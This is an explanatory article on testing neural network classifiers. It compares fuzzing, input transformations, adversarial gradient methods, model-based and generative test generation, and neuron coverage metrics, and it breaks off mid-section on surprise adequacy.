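# Fuzzing and input transformation for testing deep learning systems, compared with coverage-guided generation

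## Background: testing a network with labelled data

Deep learning testing looks for inputs on which a trained neural network gives wrong answers. A common way to find them is to alter examples whose correct answers are known and check whether the network's answers still hold. A tester might rotate or darken a photograph, add noise to a recording, or reword a sentence. Some tools make these changes at random, and others use the network's errors to guide them. Coverage-guided tools measure which parts of the network each altered input exercises and keep the inputs that exercise something new. Coverage guidance comes from ordinary software testing, where it has found many faults. Researchers first applied it to neural networks in 2017, and they still dispute whether it finds more or better errors there than simpler methods do.

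### Classifiers and test scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may assign a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals, or a file to "malicious" or "benign". The correct category for an input is its label. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, or output. A neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the neurons it feeds. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a training set, a large collection of labelled examples.

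Developers then run the network on a separate collection of labelled examples, the test set, and report the share it gets right. MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *DeepXplore*, the paper that introduced coverage to neural network testing, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained a 268-neuron network on MNIST and measured 98.96% accuracy, or 104 mistakes in 10,000 images.

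Developers often get their test set by splitting one dataset at random, so test accuracy estimates how well the network will do on more inputs from the same source. Rare inputs have little effect on it. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts images into faces and cars but misclassifies a face with a red nose, such as a clown's. Suppose one photograph in a million shows such a face. A random test set of 10,000 would then have about a 1% chance of containing one, and an error on it would lower the accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) write that test data usually don't fully represent the data a model will meet later.

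Even ordinary inputs can cause errors. One steering network that Pei and colleagues tested correctly output a left turn for a road image but a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

### Fuzzing and code coverage in ordinary software

Fuzzing is automated testing that repeatedly alters inputs and runs the system on the results. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces its origin to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities to reproduce crashes caused by line noise during remote logins. About a third of the programs they tested crashed or hung, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026).

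Purely random input tends to fail early. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) reports that a compiler given random characters rarely ran any code beyond the stage that splits text into words. Most modern fuzzers therefore begin with seeds, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes as inputs, commonly well-structured, that the fuzzer modifies to make tests. In neural network testing, a seed is an existing example, with or without a label, and a mutant is a test input that a tool makes by altering a seed. Pei and colleagues, for instance, start from unlabelled seeds and compare the answers of several networks.

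Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Its simplest form is the share of statements that at least one test has executed. A faulty line has no effect on the output until it runs, so tests that never run it cannot reveal the fault. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only when the input equals the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef, which a random 32-bit input would match about once in 4.3 billion tries.

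A test must run a faulty line to expose the fault, but running it is not always enough. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a faulty binary search, a routine for finding a number in a sorted list. The line that moves the search to the upper half skips one entry too many. When the program searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it runs the faulty line and still returns the right position. Searches for 18 and 40 expose the fault.

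*Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes the loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer, which alters a seed, runs the program on the mutant, and adds the mutant to its pool of seeds if coverage increased. The well-known fuzzer AFL works this way. Keeping these mutants lets the fuzzer build on partial progress. Suppose a program compares its input with 0xdeadbeef one byte at a time and branches after each match. Blind guessing needs billions of tries, but a fuzzer that keeps each input that matches one more byte needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all if it always changes the right byte. If the program compares all the bytes in a single step, a partial match doesn't increase coverage, so the fuzzer loses this advantage.

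Researchers still use random fuzzing. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran both Miller's original kind of random testing and AFL++, a successor to AFL, on human-written and AI-written versions of ten Linux utilities.

### Why code coverage fails for a network

A neural network runs the same routines for multiplying and adding on every input, and the difference between a good answer and a bad one lies in the weights. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. In every case, the ten inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code. For the same inputs, neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one input, ranged from 0.3% for ResNet50, a large image network, to 33.1% for LeNet-4, a small digit-recognition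 network. The threshold was 0.75, on outputs scaled where necessary to run from 0 to 1.

That result rules out code coverage, since a metric that reaches 100% after ten inputs cannot be used to distinguish a thorough test set from a careless one. It is weaker evidence in favour of neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is the better metric, but a low reading shows only that the number could still rise, and a different threshold would have given a different reading. The argument about unexecuted lines does not fully apply to neurons either, because a neuron below a threshold of 0.75 may still pass a value to the next layer, whereas a line that never ran contributed nothing to any output.

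### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

To count failures, a tester needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is right or wrong. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, regard the difficulty of automating that rule as a bottleneck for automated testing. Fuzzers of ordinary software largely avoid the problem by looking for crashes, because a crash, as McKeeman puts it, "is never the right answer". A classifier rarely crashes. It returns a category for any image of the right size, even static, and a tester can't tell from the category alone whether it is right. Paying people to label every mutated input is slow, and some tasks are hard even for experts. For example, a security professional has trouble judging whether a file is malicious without running it.

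Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose outputs are hard to check. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the correct output for an input to the correct output for an altered version of that input. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route through a large road network, but a tester can easily swap the start and the destination and check whether the program reports the same distance. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong. The same method works on the faulty binary search. Because the program found 25 at position 6, it should find the neighbouring values 18 and 40 at positions 5 and 7, and testing those searches reveals the fault that the first test missed.

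For a classifier f, a seed input x and a transformation T (an operation meant to leave the correct answer unchanged), testers check the relation f(T(x)) = f(x). For a model that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, they can require |f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. If x has a known label y, they can apply the stricter rule f(T(x)) = y, which also catches a classifier that makes the same mistake before and after the change.

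This kind of testing works only if the transformation preserves the correct answer. Chen and colleagues note that swapping the ends of a route is valid only where every road runs both ways. Similarly, turning a handwritten 6 upside down changes the correct label to 9.

In differential testing, the tester gives one input to several programs that do the same job and looks for disagreement. McKeeman used it on C compilers, and Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks, comparing three per dataset. Disagreement is good evidence of an error, but at least for compilers it isn't proof, because the C standard allows them to differ in places. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. The models must also differ enough to disagree. When Pei and colleagues compared a digit-recognition network with a variant whose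 training set differed by one example, their search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

### How inputs change and which ones survive

The designer of a test generator chooses how to alter a seed and, separately, what feedback to use when deciding which mutants to keep or pursue. Unguided generation uses no feedback from the model. Loss-guided methods use the model's loss, the error measure that training reduces. Coverage-guided methods use a coverage metric that the tool computes inside the network.

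How a tool alters inputs is largely independent of whether it uses coverage. DeepTest, a coverage-guided tool for driving models, alters road images with nine transformations, including rotation, blur, fog and rain. Zhang and colleagues describe both DeepTest and a project that used a generative network to produce new weather conditions for images from the same driving dataset, without coverage feedback. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer for image classifiers, also uses ready-made image transformations. According to Guo, Tao and colleagues in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), tools of this type use coverage only to select and keep seeds, not to alter inputs. SENSEI, a genetic search over image transformations, can use either loss or coverage as its score.

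Other tools change the input by following the gradient of an objective, meaning its slope with respect to the input. RobOT builds its objective from the loss, while DeepXplore's objective combines neuron coverage with disagreement between models.

| How the tool alters a seed | No feedback | Loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations such as rotation, blur or weather | Random transformations; generated weather | SENSEI, scored by loss | DeepTest; DeepHunter; SENSEI, scored by coverage |
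| Changes along a gradient | None, since a gradient is itself feedback | RobOT | DeepXplore |

The overlap in the top row is common. Of the 36 generators that Guo and colleagues tabulate, 13 use image transformations and 15 follow a gradient. This matters when comparing tools. If a coverage-guided tool that adds fog and rain finds more failures than an unguided tool that only rotates images, the fog and rain may explain the difference. An experiment isolates the effect of coverage only when both tools alter their seeds in the same way.

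### Mutation testing alters the model

Mutation testing sounds like fuzzing, but its purpose is to grade a test set. In ordinary software, the tester makes many slightly faulty copies of a program, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and runs the test set on each. A test set "kills" a copy if at least one test gives a different result on the copy than on the original, and the mutation score is the share of copies killed. These copies are usually called "mutants", a name also used for the changed inputs in fuzzing. To avoid confusion, *Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing* (2023) doesn't use the word "mutation" when describing fuzzing. For networks, "altered model" is a clearer name for the faulty copy.

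In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted mutation testing to deep learning. Some of their operators duplicate or mislabel training examples, or remove a layer from the training program, so the network must be retrained. Others need much less computation because they change the trained network directly, for example by adding random noise to its weights.

The ordinary score does not work well here, because a large test set kills almost any altered model. Ma and colleagues count classes instead. They first discard the tests that the original model gets wrong. A remaining test kills class c of an altered model if the original model assigns the test to c and the altered model does not. The score is the number of classes killed across all altered models, divided by the number of altered models times the number of classes. With 20 altered models and ten digit classes, there are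 200 possible kills, so a test set that achieved 130 would score 0.65. Tests near the decision boundary are the most likely to kill a class, because a small change to the model is enough to change their predicted class.

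## Turning labelled examples into new tests

Most fuzzers for neural networks avoid the need to label altered inputs by giving each mutant the label of its seed. Riccio and Tonella (2022) note in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that this relies on the assumption that the old label still applies. That assumption limits how much a tool can change an input. Small changes keep the label correct but rarely cause an error. Larger changes cause more errors, but Xie, Ma and colleagues observe in *DeepHunter* (2018) that more of these errors come from inputs that are meaningless to people.

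### A traffic sign, step by step

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) trained a network on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, and reached 99.69% accuracy. Their fuzzer, a modified version of the coverage-guided DeepHunter, starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, because a misclassified image is already a known failure. At that accuracy, about 39 of the 12,631 test images are excluded, and the rest can serve as seeds.

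Suppose the seed is an image of a 60 km/h speed limit sign, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The fuzzer picks one of DeepHunter's eight transformations at random, then a random setting from a range the tester fixed in advance. The ranges in this table are illustrative.

| Transformation | Range for this sign | Where the label would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Add between −40 and +40 to every pixel | Overexposure erases the digits |
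| Contrast | Multiply by 0.8 to 1.2 | Digits and background fade to the same grey |
| Blur | Average over 3 by 3 pixels | A wider blur makes 60 and 80 look alike |
| Noise | Add between −20 and +20 to each pixel separately | Noise drowns the digits |
| Rotation | −15° to +15° | A quarter turn makes an "ahead only" arrow point sideways |
| Translation | Up to 3 pixels | The digits leave the frame |
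| Scaling | 0.8 to 1.2 times the size | The digits shrink until they merge |
| Shearing | Up to 10% slant | The digits slant until nobody can read them |

The first four transformations change pixel values in place, and the last four are affine transformations, which move pixels to new positions. DeepHunter may apply several pixel-value changes in a row, but it allows only one affine change between the seed and the mutant. The developers adopted this rule because, in their experience, repeated affine changes tend to produce invalid images (Xie, Chen and colleagues, *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*). For example, six 15-degree rotations, each harmless on its own, could turn an image by 90 degrees.

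Suppose the fuzzer rotates the sign by 8 degrees and then brightens it by 40 levels. It checks that the pixels have not changed too much, using a rule explained below, and runs the network on the result. If the network still classifies the sign as 60 km/h, the mutant passes, and the tool uses coverage to decide whether to keep altering it. If the network classifies it as 80 km/h, the mutant is a failing input. DeepHunter compares the network's output on the mutant with its output on the seed, which is equivalent to comparing it with the label because the network classified the seed correctly.

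One seed can yield many mutants in this way, but each is only as trustworthy as the transformation ranges the tester chose. A range that suits one class may not suit another. For example, a speed limit sign is still legible when rotated 40 degrees, but an arrow rotated that far may point the wrong way.

### Limits on how much may change

DeepHunter's check uses two measurements. L₀ is the number of pixels that differ between two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Xie and colleagues accept a mutant if

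- L∞ ≤ 255, when L₀ < α × size;
- L∞ < β × 255, otherwise.

Here "size" is the number of pixels in the image, and the tester chooses α and β between 0 and 1. No pixel can change by more than 255, so the first line sets no limit. A few pixels may therefore change completely, but if many change, each may change only moderately.

With illustrative values of α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 20 of the traffic sign image's 1,024 pixels may change by any amount. If more than 20 change, each must change by less than 51 levels. The brightening by 40 levels alters nearly every pixel and passes. A second brightening by 30 levels would bring the total to 70, so DeepHunter would reject it and try another transformation, up to a fixed number of attempts.

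The rule measures the total change, so the fuzzer cannot exceed the limit by taking many small steps. It is also stricter on combinations than on single changes. Ten dead pixels stuck at white would pass on their own but fail after the brightening, because far more than 20 pixels would have changed and a black pixel that turns white changes by 255 levels.

Rotation complicates the measurement. Turning the sign moves black digits onto white background, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the upright original would show huge changes. DeepHunter therefore rotates the original by the same angle and uses it as the reference for later changes. The range of allowed angles, and not the pixel rule, is supposed to keep the rotation itself harmless. (The pseudocode in the paper nevertheless runs the pixel check on the rotation too, before it replaces the reference. A programmer who followed it literally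 would reject many rotations.)

Neither measurement depends on what the pixels depict. In a 28 by 28 MNIST digit, α = 0.02 lets 15 pixels change completely, which could close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. The rule can also be too strict. Light fog might brighten the black digits on the traffic sign by 100 levels and leave them easy to read, but DeepHunter would still reject the image.

Vekariya and colleagues dropped limits on pixel change because, they argue, such limits suit adversarial testing, where an attacker wants the alteration to go unnoticed, but may rule out ordinary changes in lighting and weather. Their fuzzer applies fog, rain, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness and contrast, which researchers commonly use to test vision systems for driving. These effects can alter the whole image, and keeping the label correct depends on which effect the tester chooses and how strong it is.

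This lets the fuzzer test conditions that occur in real camera images. It also removes the automatic check on extreme mutants, so the strength settings matter more. In dense fog, a 60 speed-limit sign is still correctly labelled, but a person looking at the image may see only grey. The label then can't be used to test the classifier, because nobody could read the sign from the image. DeepTest and DeepRoad, which simulate weather in road scenes, have the same problem.

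### Following the slope of the loss

Random noise is an inefficient way to find errors, because most of its effects cancel out. A gradient-based attack uses the model's loss to decide whether each pixel should become lighter or darker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

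x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the seed, y its label, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope at each pixel, so FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero slope by the same amount, ε, in the direction that should increase the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why the method is effective by considering the weighted sum in a single neuron. If the neuron has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε shifts the sum by ε × m × n when the signs are chosen so that the effects add up. For example, suppose a neuron has 784 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1, and every input changes by 0.01. With signs chosen this way, the sum shifts by 0.784. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.028. This advantage grows with the size of the image, even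 though the change to each pixel stays the same.

With MNIST pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. People can still read the digits after a change of this size because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank.

FGSM takes a single step, based on the slope at the seed. The slope changes as the image changes, so that one step may miss worse inputs nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail, takes many smaller steps:

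xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

1. Start from the seed or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the slope of the loss at the current image xₜ.
3. Move each pixel by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the seed back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the network makes an error or the steps run out.

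If ε is 8 levels, a pixel in a traffic sign image that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If several steps raise it to 130, the projection lowers it to 128.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The final losses for each image were close together, without outliers. They infer that other methods using only the gradient are unlikely to find inputs with much higher loss within the same perturbation limit, though isolated ones could exist. PGD is therefore a demanding baseline for any coverage-guided tool.

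With a small ε, the inherited label is about as safe as it can be, because the mutant looks almost identical to the seed. But such an input may never occur by accident. Riccio and Tonella argue that finely tuned pixel changes are hard to observe in the real world, unless a camera is faulty, and so are more relevant to security than to ordinary testing. Methods that make small changes to pixels also stay close to their seeds, so PGD will not create an image of a sign at dusk if no seed shows one.

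### Why studies separate rotation and blur

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues sort DeepHunter's transformations into two groups before comparing the tool with FGSM and PGD. They label contrast, brightness, noise and changes to individual pixels "differentiable", and translation, scaling, shearing, rotation and blur "non-differentiable".

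The names are used loosely. Xie and colleagues count blur as a pixel-value change, for example, although it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Blur is easy to differentiate, and with smooth interpolation between pixels, a program can also compute how the loss changes as an image rotates. The important difference is which images each method can produce. FGSM and PGD choose a separate small change for each pixel. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, Yang and colleagues capped that change at 0.3 for MNIST, 16/255 for CIFAR-10, and 8/255 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Rotating a sign by 8 degrees turns some pixels from black to white, which far exceeds the CIFAR-10 and SVHN limits. A network could therefore withstand every small pixel change that PGD produces and still misread a tilted sign.

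Yang and colleagues built two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one for each group of transformations, to check whether rotation and blur, rather than the lack of a gradient, put the tool at a disadvantage against PGD.

### Editing a model of the input

Pixel-level tools can easily produce images that no pen or camera would. One remedy is to describe the input by its parts and alter that description instead. Riccio and Tonella's *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) did this for handwritten digits with a tool named DeepJanus.

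DeepJanus first converts a digit into a vector drawing using a program called Potrace, which makes the image black and white, removes specks and fits smooth Bézier curves to the shape. A start point, an end point and two control points determine each curve. To make a mutant, DeepJanus picks one of these points at random, moves it by a distance between 0.01 and 0.6, and draws the result as a 28 by 28 image. This bends or stretches a stroke but keeps the digit's lines smooth.

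DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar digits, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies. Such pairs mark what Riccio and Tonella call the frontier of behaviours. Each search begins with two copies of a seed, one of them slightly altered. DeepJanus scores each copy by subtracting the network's highest confidence in any wrong class from its confidence in the seed's label, so a correct answer scores above zero and an error scores below. It then multiplies the two scores and tries to make the product small. For example, a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.4 gives 0.36, and a later pair scoring 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.03, which is closer to the frontier. A negative product means that the pair spans the frontier, with one digit classified correctly and the other misclassified.

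A second objective keeps the search from finding the same error repeatedly. It rewards pairs that differ from those already saved and penalises distance between the two members of a pair. Without the reward for difference, preliminary searches got stuck in a tiny part of the frontier.

Each failing digit therefore has a close neighbour that the network classifies correctly, but a person may not read either image as the seed's digit. A weak network may misclassify a clear 5, while a strong one may fail only when the top of the 5 has nearly closed into a 9, so the label inherited from the seed becomes less reliable as the model improves. For a network with 99.11% accuracy, people still read 69 of 90 misclassified frontier images as the seed's digit.

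DeepJanus can also test a simulated self-driving car. These tests need no inherited label, because keeping to the lane is correct on any drivable road. DeepJanus describes a road as a smooth curve through control points, moves those points, and rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square. The car then drives along the new road in the simulator, and the test fails if the car leaves its lane. The new road still might not be one that anyone would build, so Riccio and Tonella compared the roads with American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

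This approach can bend a digit or a road in ways that no pixel filter could, but someone must first supply a good description of the input. Curves defined by control points work well for pen strokes and roads, but a photograph of a dog has no comparably simple description.

### Searching inside a generative model

For photographs, a neural network can learn the description from examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that converts an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder that converts such a vector back into an image. After training on real digits, the decoder turns most vectors into images that resemble digits. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) introduced a tool that alters the latent vector and uses the decoded image as a test. Its latent vectors for MNIST have 400 numbers, while the images have 784 pixels.

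Kang and colleagues showed the benefit of searching in latent space by running the same search on pixels and on the entries of a latent vector. The search started from random values and changed one at a time. It kept each change that brought the image closer to a target level of surprise, a score for how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data. Both versions reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced static and the latent search produced something like a digit. The researchers judged the images by eye, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it shows that an unreadable image can score well on a metric computed from the network's internal activity.

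To find errors, Sinvad starts from a test image i₀ and minimises

- f(i) = ∞, if the network gives i the same class as i₀;
- f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)|, otherwise.

E is the encoder, so the second line measures how far the new image is from the seed in latent space. A genetic algorithm creates a population of vectors near E(i₀), combines and perturbs them, and keeps those with the lowest f. It thus searches for the nearest plausible image that changes the network's prediction.

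The formula contains no term for the true answer. Kang and colleagues could not tell whether one generated digit was a 4 or a 9. If the seed was a 4 and a person would now read the image as a 9, a network that answers 9 is right and the inherited label is wrong. The generated images do lie close to the network's boundary between classes. When the experimenters switched off random neurons, the variation in the network's confidence, summed over all classes, was 0.75 on the generated MNIST images and 0.14 on ordinary test images. This shows that the network is unsure, which may be the right response to an ambiguous digit.

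Sinvad can still help identify pairs of classes that a network has learned badly, even without a trustworthy label for each image. Kang and colleagues counted how often the search could turn one class into another in 1,000 attempts. They then trained networks on data with the labels of 0 and 1 deliberately mixed up. As they mixed up more labels, the search's success rate for that pair rose sooner than the error rate on the standard test set.

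### Generators that steer single features

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, can produce sharper pictures than VAEs. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Recent test tools often use StyleGAN, a GAN that gives separate control over coarse properties, such as pose and shape, and fine ones, such as texture.

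Mimicry, a tool that uses a generative model to create test images, needs no labelled seed. It gives the generator a random latent vector and a chosen class, such as the digit 7, which then serves as the image's label. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used Mimicry in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* to mix the features of that image with those of a rival class. A binary search finds the smallest amount of mixing that changes the classifier's answer. But adding more of a 1 to a 7 eventually makes it a 1, so the true label may change too. They therefore discarded mutants that differed too much from the starting image and asked people to check the rest.

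They also varied a setting called truncation, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the vector stays where it is, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Images near the average look more typical and resemble each other more. On MNIST, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of images that people accepted from 44% to 80%, but reduced the average perceptual distance between accepted images from 0.194 to 0.152. Too much truncation therefore loses some of the rare inputs that are a main reason to generate tests.

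Mixing two classes changes many features at once, so a tester cannot tell which of them caused a failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) introduces Detect, a tool that changes one feature at a time. It adjusts the individual numbers, called channels, that control StyleGAN's features. To test a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, for example, Detect generates a face and uses the gradient or small trial changes to estimate how strongly each channel affects the classifier's score. It then alters the most influential channels one by one, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence.

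Next, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, decides whether the altered feature is relevant to the task. Detect treats the two cases differently:

- If the feature is irrelevant, such as eyebrow shape or skin colour, the correct answer has not changed. Detect reports a failure if the classifier's raw score for the class moves by more than a threshold τ, even if its final answer stays the same.
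- If the feature is relevant, such as the glasses themselves, the correct answer may have changed. Detect adjusts the feature until the image lies near the classifier's boundary, and the vision-language model assigns a new label.

Detect thus drops the inherited label where it is most likely to be wrong, but the tester has to trust the vision-language model, whose mistakes lead to false or missed failures. The choice of τ also matters, because a shift in confidence is weaker evidence of a fault than a wrong answer. Because the channels do not separate features perfectly, changing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows too, and Detect then counts the whole change as relevant.

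Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, let a tester deliberately change the label. GenFuzzer, presented in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023), takes a captioned photograph, such as one of a dog in the back seat of a car, and marks the outline of the main object. It then replaces "dog" with "panda" in the caption, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the outline to match, and labels the result "panda". Repeating this for every other class puts each animal in the same back seat, which no rotation, fog filter or small pixel change could do.

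The label is now wrong whenever the generator fails to draw what the caption describes. GenFuzzer screens for this with automatic scores. SSIM compares the new picture with the original, so it penalises the change that the tester wanted. SSIM accepted 49% of the pictures made from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while FID, another image-quality score, accepted 92%. CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches a text, checks the new label most directly. It accepted 58% of the COCO pictures and 98% of those made from a dataset of leaves, but only 21% of those made from CIFAR-10, whose images are just 32 pixels wide.

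## Coverage metrics and what a high score implies

The coverage metric determines which mutants a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps, and so which inputs it explores next. Some metrics count the neurons, or the ranges of neuron output, that a test set has reached. Others compare the network's internal activity on a test with its activity on the training data.

### Counting neurons and output ranges

Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, and φ(x, n) the output of neuron n on input x. Vertical bars around a set give the number of its members. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that exceed a threshold t at least once, is then:

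NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Pei and colleagues printed this formula with "for all" in place of "for some", but their algorithm counts a neuron as covered as soon as one input activates it. A programmer who followed the printed formula would get a score that could never rise as the test set grew. Yang and colleagues give the correct version.

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron's output has crossed one threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed finer metrics in *DeepGauge*. They record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training set, call the interval between the two the neuron's major function region, and treat anything outside it as a corner case. They measure coverage of both because errors can occur in either.

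For k-multisection neuron coverage, they divide each neuron's interval into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

For the corner cases, let U be the set of neurons that rise above highₙ on at least one test, and L the set of neurons that fall below lowₙ. Neuron boundary coverage counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the high side:

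NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|

Ma and colleagues single out high outputs because research on interpreting networks suggested that very active neurons carry useful patterns.

Top-k neuron coverage compares neurons within a layer. If topₖ(x, i) is the set of k neurons in layer i with the largest outputs on input x, the metric is the share of neurons that have been in such a set at least once:

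TKNC(T, k) = |⋃ₓ ⋃ᵢ topₖ(x, i)| / |N|

A related metric, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of top neurons across all layers. It gives a count, not a percentage.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 1, and a tester runs two inputs and then a mutant:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second input | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
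| Mutant | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first two inputs activate neurons 1 and 2 but not neuron 3, so neuron coverage is 2/3. With k = 4, each neuron's range is divided into sections of width 0.25. Neuron 1 reaches its lowest and highest sections, neuron 2 reaches its lowest and third, and neuron 3 reaches only its second. The inputs therefore cover five of the twelve sections, and k-multisection coverage is 5/12. No output leaves its training range, so boundary coverage and strong activation coverage are both 0. Neurons 1 and 2 each have the largest output once, so top-1 coverage is 2/3.

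The mutant pushes neuron 1 to 1.2, above its training range. This raises boundary coverage to 1/6 and strong activation coverage to 1/3, while the other metrics do not change. So a fuzzer guided by boundary coverage would keep this mutant, while one guided by neuron coverage would drop it.

### Scores of ordinary test sets

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage that standard test sets reach without fuzzing. The networks they tested included LeNet-1, which reads digits, ResNet20, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images.

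| Metric (%) | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100 | 100 | 67.65 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 30.95 | 99.16 | 61.76 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.81 | 13.99 | 52.94 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 98.75 | 62.35 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.23 | 71.16 | 43.54 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.87 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.87 | 6.46 | 3.21 |

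Raising the neuron coverage threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts ResNet20's coverage from 99.16% to 13.99% on the same images. It also reverses which of ResNet20 and LeNet-1 has the higher coverage. A neuron coverage figure means little without its threshold, and nobody has a principled way to choose that threshold.

Scores from different experiments may not be comparable, even with identical settings. Ma and colleagues measured 43.3% boundary coverage for LeNet-1 on the MNIST test images, while Usman and colleagues measured 0.87%. The two groups used separately trained networks and different software, and either difference could explain the gap.

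ResNet20 classified 68.7% of its test images correctly, so it made about 3,130 errors on a test set with 100% neuron coverage at threshold 0. Coverage describes how varied the tests are, and a full score is no evidence that the network is accurate. These figures give little reason to follow Usman and colleagues' suggestion that developers could choose between models partly by which has higher coverage.

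### Measuring surprise

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced the surprise score that Kang and colleagues used as a search target. A good test should be surprising, but not so surprising that it no longer belongs to the task. According to *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), one advantage over neuron counts is that each input gets its own score.

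The calculation starts from an activation trace α(x), the list of outputs from a chosen group of neurons, usually one layer, on input x. Researchers turn the trace into a surprise score in three ways.

The likelihood form estimates how common such traces were in training. It places a small bell curve on each training trace and adds the curves up, a method called kernel density estimation. If f̂ is the resulting density, then

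LSA(x) = −log f̂(α(x))

and a trace in a sparse region gets a high score.

For the distance form, let a be the training example closest to x among those in the class that the network predicts for x, and let b be the training example closest to a in any other class:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

The score is high when x lies far from its own class compared with the gap between classes.

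The Mahalanobis form measures the distance from the average trace μ of the predicted class, scaled by how much traces in that class usually vary:

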